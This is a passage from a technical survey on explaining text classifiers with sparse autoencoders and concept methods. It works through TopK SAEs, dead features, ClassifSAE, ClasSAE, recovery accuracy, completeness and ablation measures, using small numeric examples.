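The loss is then just the squared error. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, adopted this TopK SAE from earlier work and scaled it up to 16 million features for GPT-4. Researchers can set the number of active features directly instead of tuning λ, and the remaining activations do not shrink. On GPT-2 small, with 32,768 features, TopK reconstructed hidden states more accurately than the L1 version at the same level of sparsity.

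K is still a guess about the data, and it is the same for every input, so a 19-word tweet gets as many active features as a 234-word film review. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, cites an experiment on artificial data with 128 known features. A TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of them at K = 20 but only 23.4% at K = 50. K can also be too small. Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE with K = 1 and unlimited features could reconstruct everything perfectly by giving each hidden state its own feature. For AG News, that would mean 120,000 features, one per training article, and no concepts. A low reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence that the features are good concepts.

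### A small example with numbers

In this example, the hidden state has three numbers, h = (3, 4, 3), and the SAE has four features, with K = 2 and b = (1, 0, 1). For simplicity, the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, and the feature names are invented. The encoder first computes h − b = (2, 4, 2), then takes its inner product with each direction.

| Feature | Direction | Inner product | Activation after TopK |
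|---|---|---|---|
| basketball | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| news agency | (0, 0, 1) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| elections | (0, 0.6, −0.8) | 0.8 | 0 |
| stock prices | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | −0.8 | 0 |

The decoder then adds up the two active directions:

ĥ = (1, 0, 1) + 4.4 · (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 2.0 · (0, 0, 1) = (3.64, 3.52, 3).

The squared error is 0.64² + 0.48² = 0.64. If the SAE had kept the "elections" activation too, the reconstruction would have been (3.64, 4, 2.36) and the error would have risen to about 0.82. That activation can appear even if the text doesn't mention elections, because the "elections" direction overlaps with "basketball", so a strong basketball activation also raises the "elections" activation. This interference is expected under superposition, and TopK removes some of it by setting small activations to zero. A trained encoder can also learn to compensate for the overlap, because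 its weights may differ from the decoder's directions.

Training now changes the two active features to reduce the remaining error. The "elections" and "stock prices" features weren't used in the reconstruction, so this text doesn't show how to improve them.

### Dead features

A feature that is never among the K largest on any text gets no such signal and usually stays useless. Researchers call this a dead feature. Gao and colleagues count a feature as dead if it has not been active for 10 million tokens, and they found that up to 90% of features were dead in SAEs trained without countermeasures. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) reports 54% to 69% dead features for a standard SAE on three layers of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google.

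The usual remedy is an auxiliary loss that trains dead features on whatever the live ones miss. Gao and colleagues take the error e = h − ĥ, reconstruct it as ê from the dead features with the largest activations (typically 512 of them), and add

L_aux = ‖e − ê‖²

to the main loss with a weight of 1/32. In the example above, e = (−0.64, 0.48, 0), so the auxiliary loss would pull dead features towards the direction (−0.8, 0.6, 0), which no live feature covers. This adds about 10% to the computing cost. Gao and colleagues also start training with each encoder direction parallel to its decoder direction. With both measures, only 7% of the features in their largest SAE were dead.

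Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, traced much of the problem to the average hidden state μ. At the start of training the biases are zero, so the inner product of a feature's encoder direction w with h has a constant part and a part that depends on the text:

w · h = w · μ + w · (h − μ).

Suppose one coordinate is always near 1,000 while the others vary by about 1. A feature with a weight of −0.01 on that coordinate starts at −10 on every text and can never become active. A feature with a weight of +0.01 is active on every text, which makes it equally uninformative. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, the share of dead features rose with the size of the average hidden state relative to the variation around it, with rank correlations of 0.82 and 0.89 for two ways a feature can die. The auxiliary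 loss can revive features that narrowly miss the TopK selection, but it does little for features whose inner products are always negative. Subtracting the average, μ, from all hidden states before training solves that problem with almost no extra computation.

Dead features were most common in this study's protein and vision models. Simon and colleagues managed to train SAEs without dead features on all their language models, so the problem looks manageable for text classifiers. A very small K could still cause some dead features. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a test suite with artificial data, found more of them when only about 15 features were active per input, even with the auxiliary loss. That result concerns two variants of the TopK SAE, but it could matter here because researchers who study classifiers have set K as low as 8.

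### Every token or only the summary token?

SAE research began with text generation, where the model predicts a new token at each position, so every token's hidden state matters. A classifier makes one prediction per text, so researchers must decide whether to train the SAE on the hidden states of all tokens or only on the hidden state that summarises the text.

*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) uses all tokens. Its tool, SAEfarer, shows an SAE's features and how they relate to a classifier's predictions. In the main example, the classifier is a BERT model fine-tuned on AG News, and the SAE has 6,144 features, eight for each of the 768 numbers in a hidden state. It is a TopK SAE with K = 8, so each token activates eight features. A text counts as activating a feature if at least one of its tokens does.

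This makes features easy to interpret, because one can see which words activate them. For instance, a feature for sports statistics is active on the scores and figures themselves. There is also far more training data, since the AG News training set has 120,000 summary tokens but more than 4.5 million words.

The drawback is that a 38-word text can activate up to about 300 features, many of which may have no effect on the label. In BERT's last layer, features on ordinary tokens cannot affect the label, because the label head receives only the CLS hidden state. In earlier layers, a token's features can affect the label through later layers, but they don't necessarily do so.

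Le Bail and colleagues train only on the summary token, so each feature describes a whole text and comes from the representation the classifier uses to make its decision. This loses the link to particular words, which they have to reconstruct afterwards with integrated gradients. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) takes an intermediate approach, using SAEs trained on general text and summing each feature's activations over all tokens.

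The summary token seems the better choice for explaining a label, since it leaves fewer features to check and all of them could affect the label. Token-level features are probably more convenient for finding quirks in the data, such as a news agency's mark.

### Which of the thousands of features to keep

A sparse autoencoder with 6,144 features has too many to read through, so a researcher needs a way to select a few. SAEfarer keeps them all but ranks them using confusion matrices, which count texts by true and predicted label. For each feature, Kerrigan and colleagues compute a matrix from only the texts that activate it. A user then picks a predicted label and a true label, and the tool ranks the features by the share of their activating texts that have that pair of labels.

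If 200 texts activate a feature and 30 of them are Sports articles that the classifier labelled World, the feature scores 15% for this error. A user who wants to know why the classifier mistook the Lithuanian basketball report for world news could start with the features that score highest for this error. A feature for "(AFP) AFP", if the SAE had learned one, might well be among them. Users can also choose "any" or "different" in place of a label, for example to rank features by their overall error rate.

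These rankings have two weaknesses. First, a feature that is active on only three texts, all misclassified, has an error rate of 100% and goes to the top of the list, so users also need to check the activation rate, which the tool displays. Second, the scores are correlations, so users can't tell from them whether a feature causes the errors or only marks a kind of article that is hard to classify for other reasons.

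Post-hoc concept methods return a fixed number of concepts, so comparing an SAE with them requires selecting a set number of its features, not just ranking them. Le Bail and colleagues keep 20 features from their plain TopK SAE. After training the SAE, they fit a logistic probe, a simple linear model that predicts the label from the activations, and use it to choose the features that matter for the task. They set all other activations to zero when they test the concepts.

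The SAE's features are fixed before the probe selects among them. The SAE was trained only to reconstruct hidden states, and it spreads the information in each one over 4,096 features, so there may be no set of 20 that contains the information needed for classification. One idea can also be split among several features, of which the probe keeps only some.

*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) provides some evidence that good reconstruction does not ensure good features. It tested SAEs on sentence representations whose correct concepts were known in advance, such as the word "see" in the verb position. TopK SAEs reconstructed the representations well but matched these concepts less closely than supervised SAEs, which were trained with concept labels. That result is expected given the labels, but it suggests that someone who knows what the features are for should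 use that knowledge during training.

### ClassifSAE: choosing the features during training

ClassifSAE, the method of Le Bail and colleagues, does this using the classifier's own predictions, the only supervision that is always available. It first runs every training text through the classifier and stores the summary token's hidden state h with the predicted label ŷ. As in HI-Concept, the target is ŷ rather than the dataset's label.

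They then train a TopK SAE with K = 10 and twice as many features as h has numbers. Its loss is

L_TopK = ‖h − ĥ‖² / ‖h − h̄‖² + α L_aux,

where h̄ is the average hidden state in the batch. The first term would be 1 for an SAE that always returned this average and 0 for a perfect one. Against dead features they use "ghost grads", an earlier relative of the auxiliary loss described above.

The training data are much scarcer than in other SAE research. Le Bail and colleagues train on 10 million hidden states, which takes about 83 passes through AG News and more than 800 through the 12,000 tweets of TweetEval Offensive. They found that some features then become active on a very large share of the texts and correlate strongly with one another, which they attribute to the repetition. On Pythia-1B and AG News, the features kept from the plain SAE were active on 26% of texts on average. Each label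 covers only 25% of the articles, so many of these features must have been active across several labels.

**The joint classifier.** Before training starts, Le Bail and colleagues reserve a small subset of the features, z_class, usually 20. A linear classifier g predicts ŷ from these activations alone, and its cross-entropy loss is

L_class = CE(g(z_class), ŷ).

For AG News, g has 20 weights and one bias for each of the four labels, or 84 parameters in total. Its loss also changes the SAE's encoder, so the SAE learns to put the information that determines the label into the reserved features. The other 4,076 features can encode whatever else the reconstruction needs. The SAE and the feature selection are therefore trained together, whereas the logistic probe selects features from an SAE that has already been trained.

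The joint classifier also replaces the upper part of the language model during training, so ClassifSAE, unlike ConceptSHAP and HI-Concept, needs only the stored hidden states and labels. This makes it considerably faster to train.

The substitute 84-parameter classifier may rely on information in the hidden state that correlates with the label but that the real upper layers ignore. Le Bail and colleagues argue that a linear classifier is sufficient in deep layers, where the labels are already well separated, but this argument concerns only accuracy. Only testing the features on the real classifier's upper layers can show whether it uses them too, and Le Bail and colleagues run this test after training.

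**The activation-rate penalty.** The joint classifier creates another risk. The easiest way for 20 features to predict four labels is to have one feature per label and leave the rest unused, and this would again explain "World" by "World". To avoid broad features, Le Bail and colleagues set a target γ for the largest share of texts on which any feature should be active. In a batch of B texts, each feature may be active on T = γB of them without penalty. The penalty is the sum of all activations beyond these:

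L_sparse = Σⱼ Σ_{i ∉ Iⱼ} |zᵢʲ|,

where zᵢʲ is the activation of feature j on text i, and Iⱼ contains the T texts with the largest activations of feature j.

With a batch of ten texts and γ = 0.2, T = 2. If a feature has activations of 5, 4, 1 and 0.5 on four texts and 0 on the other six, the penalty excludes the 5 and the 4 and equals 1.5. It pushes the two weak activations towards zero without shrinking the strong ones, whereas an ordinary L1 penalty would shrink all four. The actual settings are a batch size of B = 500 and γ = 0.1, so the penalty excludes each feature's activations on 50 texts per batch.

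TopK limits how many features are active for each text, while this penalty limits how many texts activate each feature. Le Bail and colleagues chose a penalty over a strict cut-off because batches vary by chance. If a batch had unusually many basketball reports, a strict cut-off could force a basketball feature to ignore some of them.

The penalty discourages features from copying labels. If each feature is active on at most 10% of texts, it takes at least three features to cover an AG News label, which applies to 25% of texts, and at least five to cover an IMDB label, which applies to half the reviews. The penalty also keeps explanations short. Twenty features, each active on 10% of texts, give an average of two active concepts per text, close to the three active on the basketball report.

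The three features for Sports may not represent three different ideas, since they could divide the sports articles arbitrarily. The published examples are encouraging, although they were selected and may not be typical. For GPT-J on AG News, GPT-4 summarised one concept with the keywords "Tech" and "Corporations" and another with "Cybersecurity" and "Spam".

**The combined loss.** The full objective is

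L = 0.01 · L_TopK + 1 · L_class + 0.01 · L_sparse.

The three loss terms have different scales, so the joint classifier's hundredfold larger weight doesn't mean it matters a hundred times more than the others. L_sparse is a sum over thousands of features and hundreds of texts, so it can be large even after multiplication by 0.01. Reconstruction does have little influence on the total loss. Going from the batch average to a perfect reconstruction lowers the total by only about 0.01, while going from random guessing among four labels to certainty about the correct one lowers it by about 1.4. Once the joint classifier reproduces nearly all the labels, however, its term is close to zero, and the other two terms can shape the features.

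After training, Le Bail and colleagues set all but the reserved features to zero and drop any reserved feature that is almost never active. This leaves at most 20 concepts. They assign each concept to the label whose texts give it the highest average activation.

### What each addition contributes

ClassifSAE adds a joint classifier and an activation-rate penalty to a plain TopK SAE. Le Bail and colleagues tested SAEs with neither component, each one alone, and both, using Pythia-1B and AG News. When there was no joint classifier, they used a logistic probe to select features. They tested each variant with 512, 2,048 and 4,096 features.

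They measured causal effect by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the label probabilities when one concept's activation is set to zero. If the probabilities for the four labels change from (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) to (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1), the distance is 0.3. They averaged this distance only over texts that activated the concept. They measured interpretability with ConceptSim, the average similarity between sentences that activate the same concept, computed using a separate model that turns sentences into vectors.

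| Components | Causal effect | ConceptSim |
|---|---|---|
| neither | lowest | lowest |
| joint classifier only | much higher | below the versions with the penalty |
| activation-rate penalty only | below the versions with the joint classifier | highest |
| both (ClassifSAE) | high | high |

These results fit the purpose of each component. The joint classifier concentrates the label information in a few features, so removing one of them changes the output more. The penalty limits each feature to a tenth of the texts, which are more likely to resemble each other, if only because they can all have the same label. Part of the gain in ConceptSim may therefore come from separating the four news topics better rather than finding finer ideas within them.

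ConceptSim is highest with the penalty alone and drops somewhat when the joint classifier is added. Le Bail and colleagues consider the combination the best trade-off among causal effect, ConceptSim and recovery accuracy, the share of predictions that survive the reconstruction. This is reasonable, but someone who cares mainly about readable concepts could choose differently. The test covers only one classifier and one dataset, with a single random seed, so it shows that the components can work as intended but gives little evidence of how large their effects are elsewhere.

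With the joint classifier, the causal effect grew markedly as the SAE got larger. Yet the concepts were still competitive with 512 features, a quarter of the number of dimensions. SAEs were originally used because they can represent more directions than there are dimensions, which an SAE of that size can't do. When the aim is to find 20 concepts for four labels, much of the benefit may come from sparsity and supervision, and less from separating thousands of superposed ideas.

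### ClasSAE: assigning every feature to classes

*ClasSAE* (Stępień, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) also uses class labels to train an SAE. It learns a matrix M with one row per feature and one column per class, whose entries range from 0 to 1 and measure how much each feature belongs to each class. A feature can belong to several classes. Unlike the similarly named ClassifSAE, ClasSAE does not reserve a small subset of features.

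For an input of class c, the method computes what share of the active features belongs to that class:

s_c = (1/k) Σᵢ pᵢ M_ic,

where k is the number of active features and pᵢ is close to 1 if feature i is among them and close to 0 otherwise. If eight features are active on a picture of a Siamese cat and six of them belong to the class "Siamese cat", the score is 0.75. Training adds an agreement loss to the usual reconstruction loss, which rewards a high score for the correct class relative to the other classes.

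Without a further constraint, M could assign every feature to every class and make all scores equal to 1. Stępień and colleagues therefore fix the sum of M's entries. In their experiments with 1,000 classes, this sum allows an average of 40 classes per feature. Training can distribute the total unevenly, so some features serve one class and others serve many.

Strict TopK either keeps a feature or drops it, and small changes in the weights usually don't change which features it keeps, so the selection gives training no gradient. Stępień and colleagues replace it in the agreement loss with a smooth version that lets features just below the cut-off count a little. The loss can then change which features are active, as well as which classes they belong to. In ClassifSAE, the corresponding training signal comes through the joint classifier and changes how strongly the reserved features activate.

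Stępień and colleagues tested ClasSAE only on images. They decomposed the representations of ImageNet images in CLIP, a model that relates images to text, into 16,384 features, with about 380 active at a time. They also show a few examples from DINOv3, another vision model. They trained on the dataset's own labels, so the features describe object classes and do not explain any classifier's decisions. Explaining a text classifier would require training on its predicted labels instead, which seems easy to do.

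The image results suggest what to expect from such a version. ClasSAE reconstructed the representations less accurately, capturing 93.4% of their variance, compared with 97.3% for an SAE with the same sparsity rule and no labels. With randomly shuffled labels, the figure was 97.7%, so the drop came from learning the classes and not from the additions to the SAE. But ClasSAE had no dead features, whereas 29% of features were dead in the SAE without labels.

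Another result is less promising for short explanations. Stępień and colleagues removed the features most relevant to one class and measured how much this damaged recognition of that class without affecting others. With 600 features removed, ClasSAE scored 0.51 and the SAE without labels scored 0.05. With only 20 removed, ClasSAE scored 0.08 and the SAE without labels scored 0.45. They explain that ClasSAE needs more features to represent a class. This is not a problem for erasing a class from a model, but explaining a news classifier with 20 concepts in total would require few features per class.

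## Can the classifier's predictions be recovered from the concepts?

Reducing a hidden state of 2,048 numbers to twenty concepts always loses some information. If the label depended on the lost information, the concepts can't explain the decision, however readable they are. Researchers check this by reconstructing the hidden state from the concepts, passing it to the upper part of the classifier, and seeing whether the predicted label stays the same.

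### Recovery accuracy

Le Bail and colleagues use recovery accuracy (RAcc), the share of texts whose predicted label stays the same:

RAcc = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[ argmax f≥ℓ(hᵢ) = argmax f≥ℓ(ĥᵢ) ]

Here N is the number of test texts, argmax returns the label with the highest score, and 1[…] equals 1 if the two labels agree and 0 otherwise.

The table lists ten invented film-review sentences. The last column gives the label that the upper part of the classifier outputs when it receives the reconstruction ĥ instead of the hidden state h.

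| Sentence | True label | Classifier | From reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A joy from start to finish. | positive | positive | positive |
| The script is a mess. | negative | negative | negative |
| I would gladly watch it again. | positive | positive | positive |
| Not bad at all. | positive | negative | positive |
| Two hours I will never get back. | negative | positive | positive |
| Fine acting, but the plot goes nowhere. | negative | negative | positive |
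| The cast is superb. | positive | positive | positive |
| Dull and far too long. | negative | negative | negative |
| Funny, warm and clever. | positive | positive | positive |
| The worst film of the year. | negative | negative | negative |

The last two columns agree on eight of the ten sentences, so recovery accuracy is 80%. "Two hours I will never get back" counts as a success because the reconstruction reproduces the classifier's mistake. "Not bad at all" counts as a failure, even though the reconstruction gives the correct label. This scoring is appropriate if the aim is to explain this classifier rather than build a better one.

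An 80% score is not very impressive, because a reconstruction could ignore the text, always produce "positive", and still score 50% here. If a classifier labels 70% of tweets as non-offensive, always producing "non-offensive" would score 70%. Le Bail and colleagues tuned every method to keep recovery accuracy above 80%, which is a reasonable minimum for four news topics of equal size but a fairly weak one for two labels of unequal size.

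### Why a poor reconstruction can still give the right label

Reconstruction error, ‖h − ĥ‖², counts a mistake equally in every direction. The upper part of the classifier does not. In the small SAE example above, the hidden state was h = (3, 4, 3) and the reconstruction was ĥ = (3.64, 3.52, 3), with a squared error of 0.64. Suppose the upper part computes two scores:

Sports = 0.6h₁ + 0.8h₂ − 0.5h₃

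Business = 0.8h₁ − 0.6h₂

The Sports score is 3.5 for both vectors because the error is at right angles to the Sports weights. The Business score rises from 0 to 0.8, still far below 3.5, so the label remains Sports. Adding (30, 40, 100) to the reconstruction would change neither score, but it would make the reconstruction error very large.

In real classifiers, much more of the reconstruction error can be harmless. If BERT's label head is a single matrix with four rows, one per news topic, then at least 764 of the 768 dimensions of the hidden state have no effect on the scores. Le Bail and colleagues prefer recovery accuracy because later layers can discard directions that don't matter for the label, and a method shouldn't be penalized for failing to reproduce them.

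A reconstruction can also be close to the original hidden state and still change the prediction, since a small error in a sensitive direction can flip the label of a borderline text. Zhao and colleagues give some evidence that matching hidden states isn't enough. When they removed the term that matches label probabilities from HI-Concept's loss, recovery accuracy for BERT on AG News fell from 99.90% to 68.00%, although the loss still included the term for reconstructing the hidden state. It also still included the causality term, which makes predictions easier to change, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of matching hidden states.

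### The completeness score

Yeh and colleagues start from a different question: how accurate could the classifier be if it received only the concept activations z? Let g be a decoder that turns z into a hidden state, and let y be the true label from the dataset. The best achievable accuracy is

A_c = sup_g P[ y = argmax f≥ℓ(g(z)) ],

where sup_g means the highest value that any decoder can reach. This number is hard to interpret alone, since 60% would be poor for two labels and decent for ten. Yeh and colleagues therefore subtract the accuracy of random guessing, A_r, and divide by what the full classifier, with accuracy A_f, gains over guessing:

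η = (A_c − A_r) / (A_f − A_r).

This is the score that the Shapley values divide among the concepts. Nobody can try every decoder, so they train one small network as g. The classifier's accuracy is about 0.9 and chance is 0.5, so the completeness of 0.97 for their four IMDB concepts means an accuracy of about 0.5 + 0.97 × 0.4 ≈ 0.89, roughly one percentage point below the classifier's.

Completeness can differ from agreement with the classifier because y is the true label. In the ten sentences above, the classifier is right on eight, and so is the reconstruction, which corrects one of the classifier's mistakes and introduces another. If no decoder does better, completeness is (0.8 − 0.5) / (0.8 − 0.5) = 1, although two of the ten predictions have changed. If the reconstruction had corrected both mistakes and changed nothing else, completeness would be about 1.67, with recovery accuracy still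 at 80%.

Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2024), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations*, object to the use of true labels. If a model decides on loans, they argue, whether the borrower later repaid is irrelevant to how the borrower's profession influenced the decision. They replace y with the model's own prediction. The full classifier then agrees with itself every time, so A_f = 1, and A_c becomes the recovery accuracy of the best decoder:

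η = (RAcc − A_r) / (1 − A_r).

In this version, completeness is recovery accuracy rescaled so that chance is zero. A recovery accuracy of 95% becomes 0.93 with four labels and 0.90 with two. The rescaling makes datasets with different numbers of labels easier to compare.

Feng and colleagues also prove a formula for the simplest case, with two labels coded as +1 and −1 and one concept that is either present or absent:

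A_c = ½ + ½ · [ P(present) · |average label if present| + P(absent) · |average label if absent| ].

Suppose a "boredom" concept is present in 40% of film reviews, and the classifier labels 90% of these negative and 70% of the others positive. The average labels for the two groups are −0.8 and +0.4, so A_c = 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.78. This is the accuracy of guessing "negative" when boredom is present and "positive" otherwise.

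The formula doesn't account for whether the classifier uses the concept, so a concept that merely accompanies negative reviews would score just as well if it had the same frequencies. Feng and colleagues describe completeness as a measure of sufficiency, meaning whether knowing the concept is enough to predict the label, not whether the concept is necessary for the prediction.

### When all concepts but one score zero

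Completeness is a property of a set of concepts, and reading it as a sum of separate contributions can be misleading. Yeh and colleagues illustrate this with a model that outputs the exclusive or (XOR) of m concepts, which is 1 if an odd number of them are present and 0 otherwise. Each concept is present with probability ½, independently of the others.

Suppose there are three concepts, and we know that the first is present and the second is absent. The output is 1 if the third is absent and 0 if it is present. Both cases are equally likely, so the best guess is right half the time. The same is true for every other combination of the first two. Two of the three concepts therefore have a completeness of (0.5 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0, and adding the third raises it to 1. The same happens with 20 concepts, where any 19 have a completeness of 0.

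All three concepts matter, even though the gain appears only when the third is added. The Shapley value correctly gives each concept one third of the gain, because whichever is added last gets the whole gain and each is equally likely to be last.

Negation is a familiar example. "Good" and "not bad" are positive, while "bad" and "not good" are negative. If the four phrases are equally common, neither the adjective nor the presence of "not" predicts the sentiment alone. The problem is probably milder in the final hidden state, because a label head that only computes weighted sums can't make the effect of one direction depend on another. Earlier layers must already have combined "not" and "bad" into something positive. Someone extracting concepts from those earlier layers should be more careful about discarding a concept because it adds nothing on its own.

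### What a high score proves

A high recovery accuracy shows that the activations and the decoder together contain enough information to reproduce the labels. They can easily do so without explaining anything. Four concepts that only repeat the news labels, such as a "World" concept for the World label, would reach 100% if the decoder outputs the average hidden state for each label and the classifier classifies each average as that label. Neither recovery accuracy nor completeness penalizes this.

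Another difficulty is that successful recovery may be due partly to the decoder rather than the concepts. ConceptSHAP and HI-Concept both use a two-layer network as the decoder. Suppose the activation of a single concept lies between 0.3 and 0.4 for World articles, between 0.4 and 0.5 for Sports, between 0.5 and 0.6 for Business, and above that for Sci/Tech. The network could learn to map each interval to a suitable hidden state. One concept would then recover every label, even though no idea grows steadily stronger from World through Sports and Business to Sci/Tech. A linear decoder is less able to use these intervals, because changing one concept's activation moves the reconstruction only along a straight line.

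Yeh and colleagues have partial evidence that the decoder can't recover the labels from any set of concepts. When they trained a version of their method without the objective of recovering labels, its completeness was much lower, both on artificial shapes and on photographs of animals. A stricter control for text would be to train the decoder on 20 random directions. Labels are well separated in the late layers of a fine-tuned classifier, and random directions probably preserve a good deal of that separation. If the decoder reached 95% with random directions, a score of 97% with learned concepts would mean very little.

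Recovery accuracy also fails to distinguish between methods when it is close to 100%. For BERT, averaged over four datasets, Le Bail and colleagues report a recovery accuracy of 99.52% for ICA and 99.33% for HI-Concept. That difference would amount to about four of the 2,000 test tweets in TweetEval Offensive. But removing a concept flipped the label in 2.48% of cases for ICA and 29.66% for HI-Concept. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern when they removed the causality term from their own method. Recovery accuracy went from 99.90% to 99.92%, while the average impact of a concept fell from 0.058 to 0.029.

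Threshold tuning makes recovery accuracy even less useful for ranking methods. Le Bail and colleagues started ConceptSHAP with a threshold of 0.3 and lowered it whenever recovery accuracy was too low, so its final accuracy depends partly on when they stopped lowering the threshold. Lower thresholds also produce concepts that are active on more texts.

Recovery is still worth measuring because a low score is a good reason to reject a set of concepts, though a high score is only weak evidence in its favour. In the ConSim study, Poché and colleagues tested how well a language model could predict a classifier's labels after seeing an explanation. Methods that did better on completeness and similar measures tended to rank higher in this test. But SVD did well on several of these measures, and its concepts ranked below giving the language model no explanation.

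### How many concepts are enough?

Zhao and colleagues trained HI-Concept with 3, 5, 10, 50 and 100 concepts on BERT's last layer for AG News. Impact peaked at five concepts, but ten gave better recovery accuracy. They describe a trade-off in which more concepts raise recovery but having about as many concepts as classes maximises impact.

The trade-off holds only over part of this range. Zhao and colleagues report in their appendix that with 50 and 100 concepts the model "fails to learn completely", which they attribute to the noise that too many concepts introduce. Adding a concept can never lower a set's true completeness, because the best decoder could always ignore it, so the failure must come from training.

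Averaging also partly explains why impact peaks when the number of concepts is near the number of labels. Zhao and colleagues average impact over concepts, so if ten concepts share the information that five used to carry, removing any one of them will usually matter less. The peak doesn't show that five concepts explain the classifier better than ten, and the concepts' keywords tended to become more coherent as the number of concepts grew. Zhao and colleagues recommend more concepts for datasets with more labels, and they used ten in their main experiments.

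Poché and colleagues tried between 3 and 500 concepts and chose the number that best helped a language model predict the classifier's labels. The best number was often very high. They suggest this is because they showed the language model only the most important concepts, so extracting more didn't make the explanation longer.

### What can be proved

Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, connect reconstruction and recovery mathematically. They define three errors, each a root mean square over inputs:

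- RE, the reconstruction error, is the distance between h and ĥ.
- FE, the fidelity error, is the distance between the classifier's output scores for h and for ĥ.
- MCE, the model completeness error, is the smallest distance to the original scores that any function of the concept activations can achieve.

They prove that

MCE ≤ FE ≤ L · RE,

where L is the largest factor by which the upper part of the classifier can magnify a change in the hidden state. The first inequality holds because decoding the activations and running the upper part is one of the functions that MCE considers. The second follows from the definition of L. A perfect reconstruction therefore guarantees complete concepts, and a good one guarantees nearly complete concepts if L is not too large. This gives methods such as PCA and plain SAEs, which never use the label, some justification.

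The guarantee doesn't work in reverse, since concepts can be complete even when the reconstruction is terrible. It is also quite loose. Kůr and colleagues tested it on ResNet-50, an image classifier, with five extraction methods and 5, 25 or 50 concepts. Just before the final layer, the fidelity error was only about a quarter of the bound, mainly because most reconstruction errors lay in directions that hardly affect the output. They also trained flexible replacements for the decoder and upper part, which lowered the error by at most about 9%. This suggests that a more powerful decoder adds little when the concepts come from reconstruction, at least for images.

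The bounds also apply to scores, not labels. If a tweet's top two scores are 2.1 and 2.0, a tiny change can flip the label, while a news item with top scores of 8 and 1 can keep its label after a large change. A small fidelity error therefore doesn't determine recovery accuracy, which also depends on how many texts are borderline.

Kůr and colleagues also establish when one can split a prediction into contributions from individual concepts. If the decoder and the upper part both compute only weighted sums plus constants, the contributions add up exactly to the score of the reconstruction. In the example with the Sports score, the reconstruction was (1, 0, 1) plus 4.4 times the "basketball" direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) and 2.0 times the "news agency" direction (0, 0, 1). Applying the Sports weights to each part gives

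0.1 (constant) + 4.4 (basketball) − 1.0 (news agency) = 3.5.

Adding a concept to an empty reconstruction, removing it from the full one, and multiplying its activation by the gradient of the score all give the same contribution, which is 4.4 for basketball. The sum is the score of the reconstruction, so it can differ from the original score by the fidelity error. This additivity holds only for scores, not probabilities, because softmax is not a weighted sum.

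The result covers PCA, ICA, NMF and SAEs when the researcher cuts the classifier just before a label head that is a single matrix. It doesn't cover ConceptSHAP or HI-Concept, whose decoders are nonlinear networks, or any method applied to a decoder-only model with a whole block of layers above the cut. For these cases, Kůr and colleagues prove a bound that depends on the output's curvature with respect to the activations. In their test with a nonlinear decoder, the bound was at least hundreds of times larger than the actual error, which is too loose to guarantee much in practice.

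## Do the extracted concepts cause the predictions?

Recovery accuracy doesn't show whether the classifier uses a concept or the concept merely accompanies the label. Ablation tests causation better, by removing a concept and measuring whether the prediction changes. But it is a weaker test than it looks, mainly because it changes a reconstruction inside the network, not the text.

### Three measures of an ablation

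Let ĥ be the reconstruction from all the concepts, and ĥ∖j the reconstruction after concept j's activation becomes zero or some other constant. Le Bail and colleagues define three measures of the difference, which for N texts are:

ΔAccⱼ = | Acc(f≥ℓ(ĥ)) − Acc(f≥ℓ(ĥ∖j)) |

Flipⱼ = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[ argmax f≥ℓ(ĥᵢ) ≠ argmax f≥ℓ(ĥᵢ∖j) ]

TVDⱼ = (1/N) Σᵢ ½ ‖ f≥ℓ(ĥᵢ) − f≥ℓ(ĥᵢ∖j) ‖₁

These are the accuracy change, the label-flip rate and the total variation distance. Acc is the share of correct labels, and f≥ℓ here outputs label probabilities.

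The change in accuracy can miss large effects. If an ablation flips 30 labels, correcting 15 mistakes and introducing 15 new ones, accuracy stays the same. The label-flip rate counts all 30 flips but ignores how far the probabilities moved. With two labels, a fall in the probability of "positive" from 0.51 to 0.49 counts as a flip, but a fall from 0.95 to 0.55 does not. Total variation distance captures the size of these changes, which is 0.02 for the first and 0.40 for the second. The choice of measure seems to matter little in practice, because Le Bail and colleagues found that the three were highly correlated and ranked the methods in the same order. They therefore report only label flips in their main comparison.

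Zhao and colleagues define accuracy change differently for HI-Concept. They measure the change in recovery accuracy, where a label is correct if it matches the classifier's own prediction. If the full reconstruction recovers every label, each flip lowers recovery accuracy, so the accuracy change equals the label-flip rate. The two can differ a lot if recovery is poor.

### Global and conditional effects

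Suppose a concept is active in 50 of 1,000 sentences, and ablating it flips 30 labels. Its global effect is the label-flip rate over all the sentences, 30/1,000 = 3%. Its conditional effect is the rate over only the sentences that contain the concept, 30/50 = 60%.

Le Bail and colleagues take this distinction from causal inference. The average treatment effect is the expected change across a whole population, and the average treatment effect on the treated is the change among those who actually received the treatment. Here the "treated" texts are those in which the concept is active. Setting an activation to zero does nothing if it was zero already, so

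global rate = activation rate × conditional rate,

which in the example is 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.03. A concept that is active in 5% of texts can therefore never have a global rate above 5%, however decisive it is in those texts. Le Bail and colleagues report conditional rates in order not to penalise sparse concepts for being sparse.

Conditional rates are biased in the other direction. ICA's concepts are active on every text, so their global and conditional rates are the same, and both include many texts in which the concept is barely present. Counting only the texts with the highest 10% of activations, as COCKATIEL does, would probably raise ICA's conditional rate.

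A conditional rate also does not show how often a concept matters. A concept that is active on two texts and flips both predictions has a rate of 100%. Le Bail and colleagues average the rates of all concepts with equal weight, so this concept would count as much as one that is active on a thousand texts. They drop concepts that are almost never active, which limits the problem, but it is still safer to read a conditional rate together with the activation rate.

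### What an ablation changes

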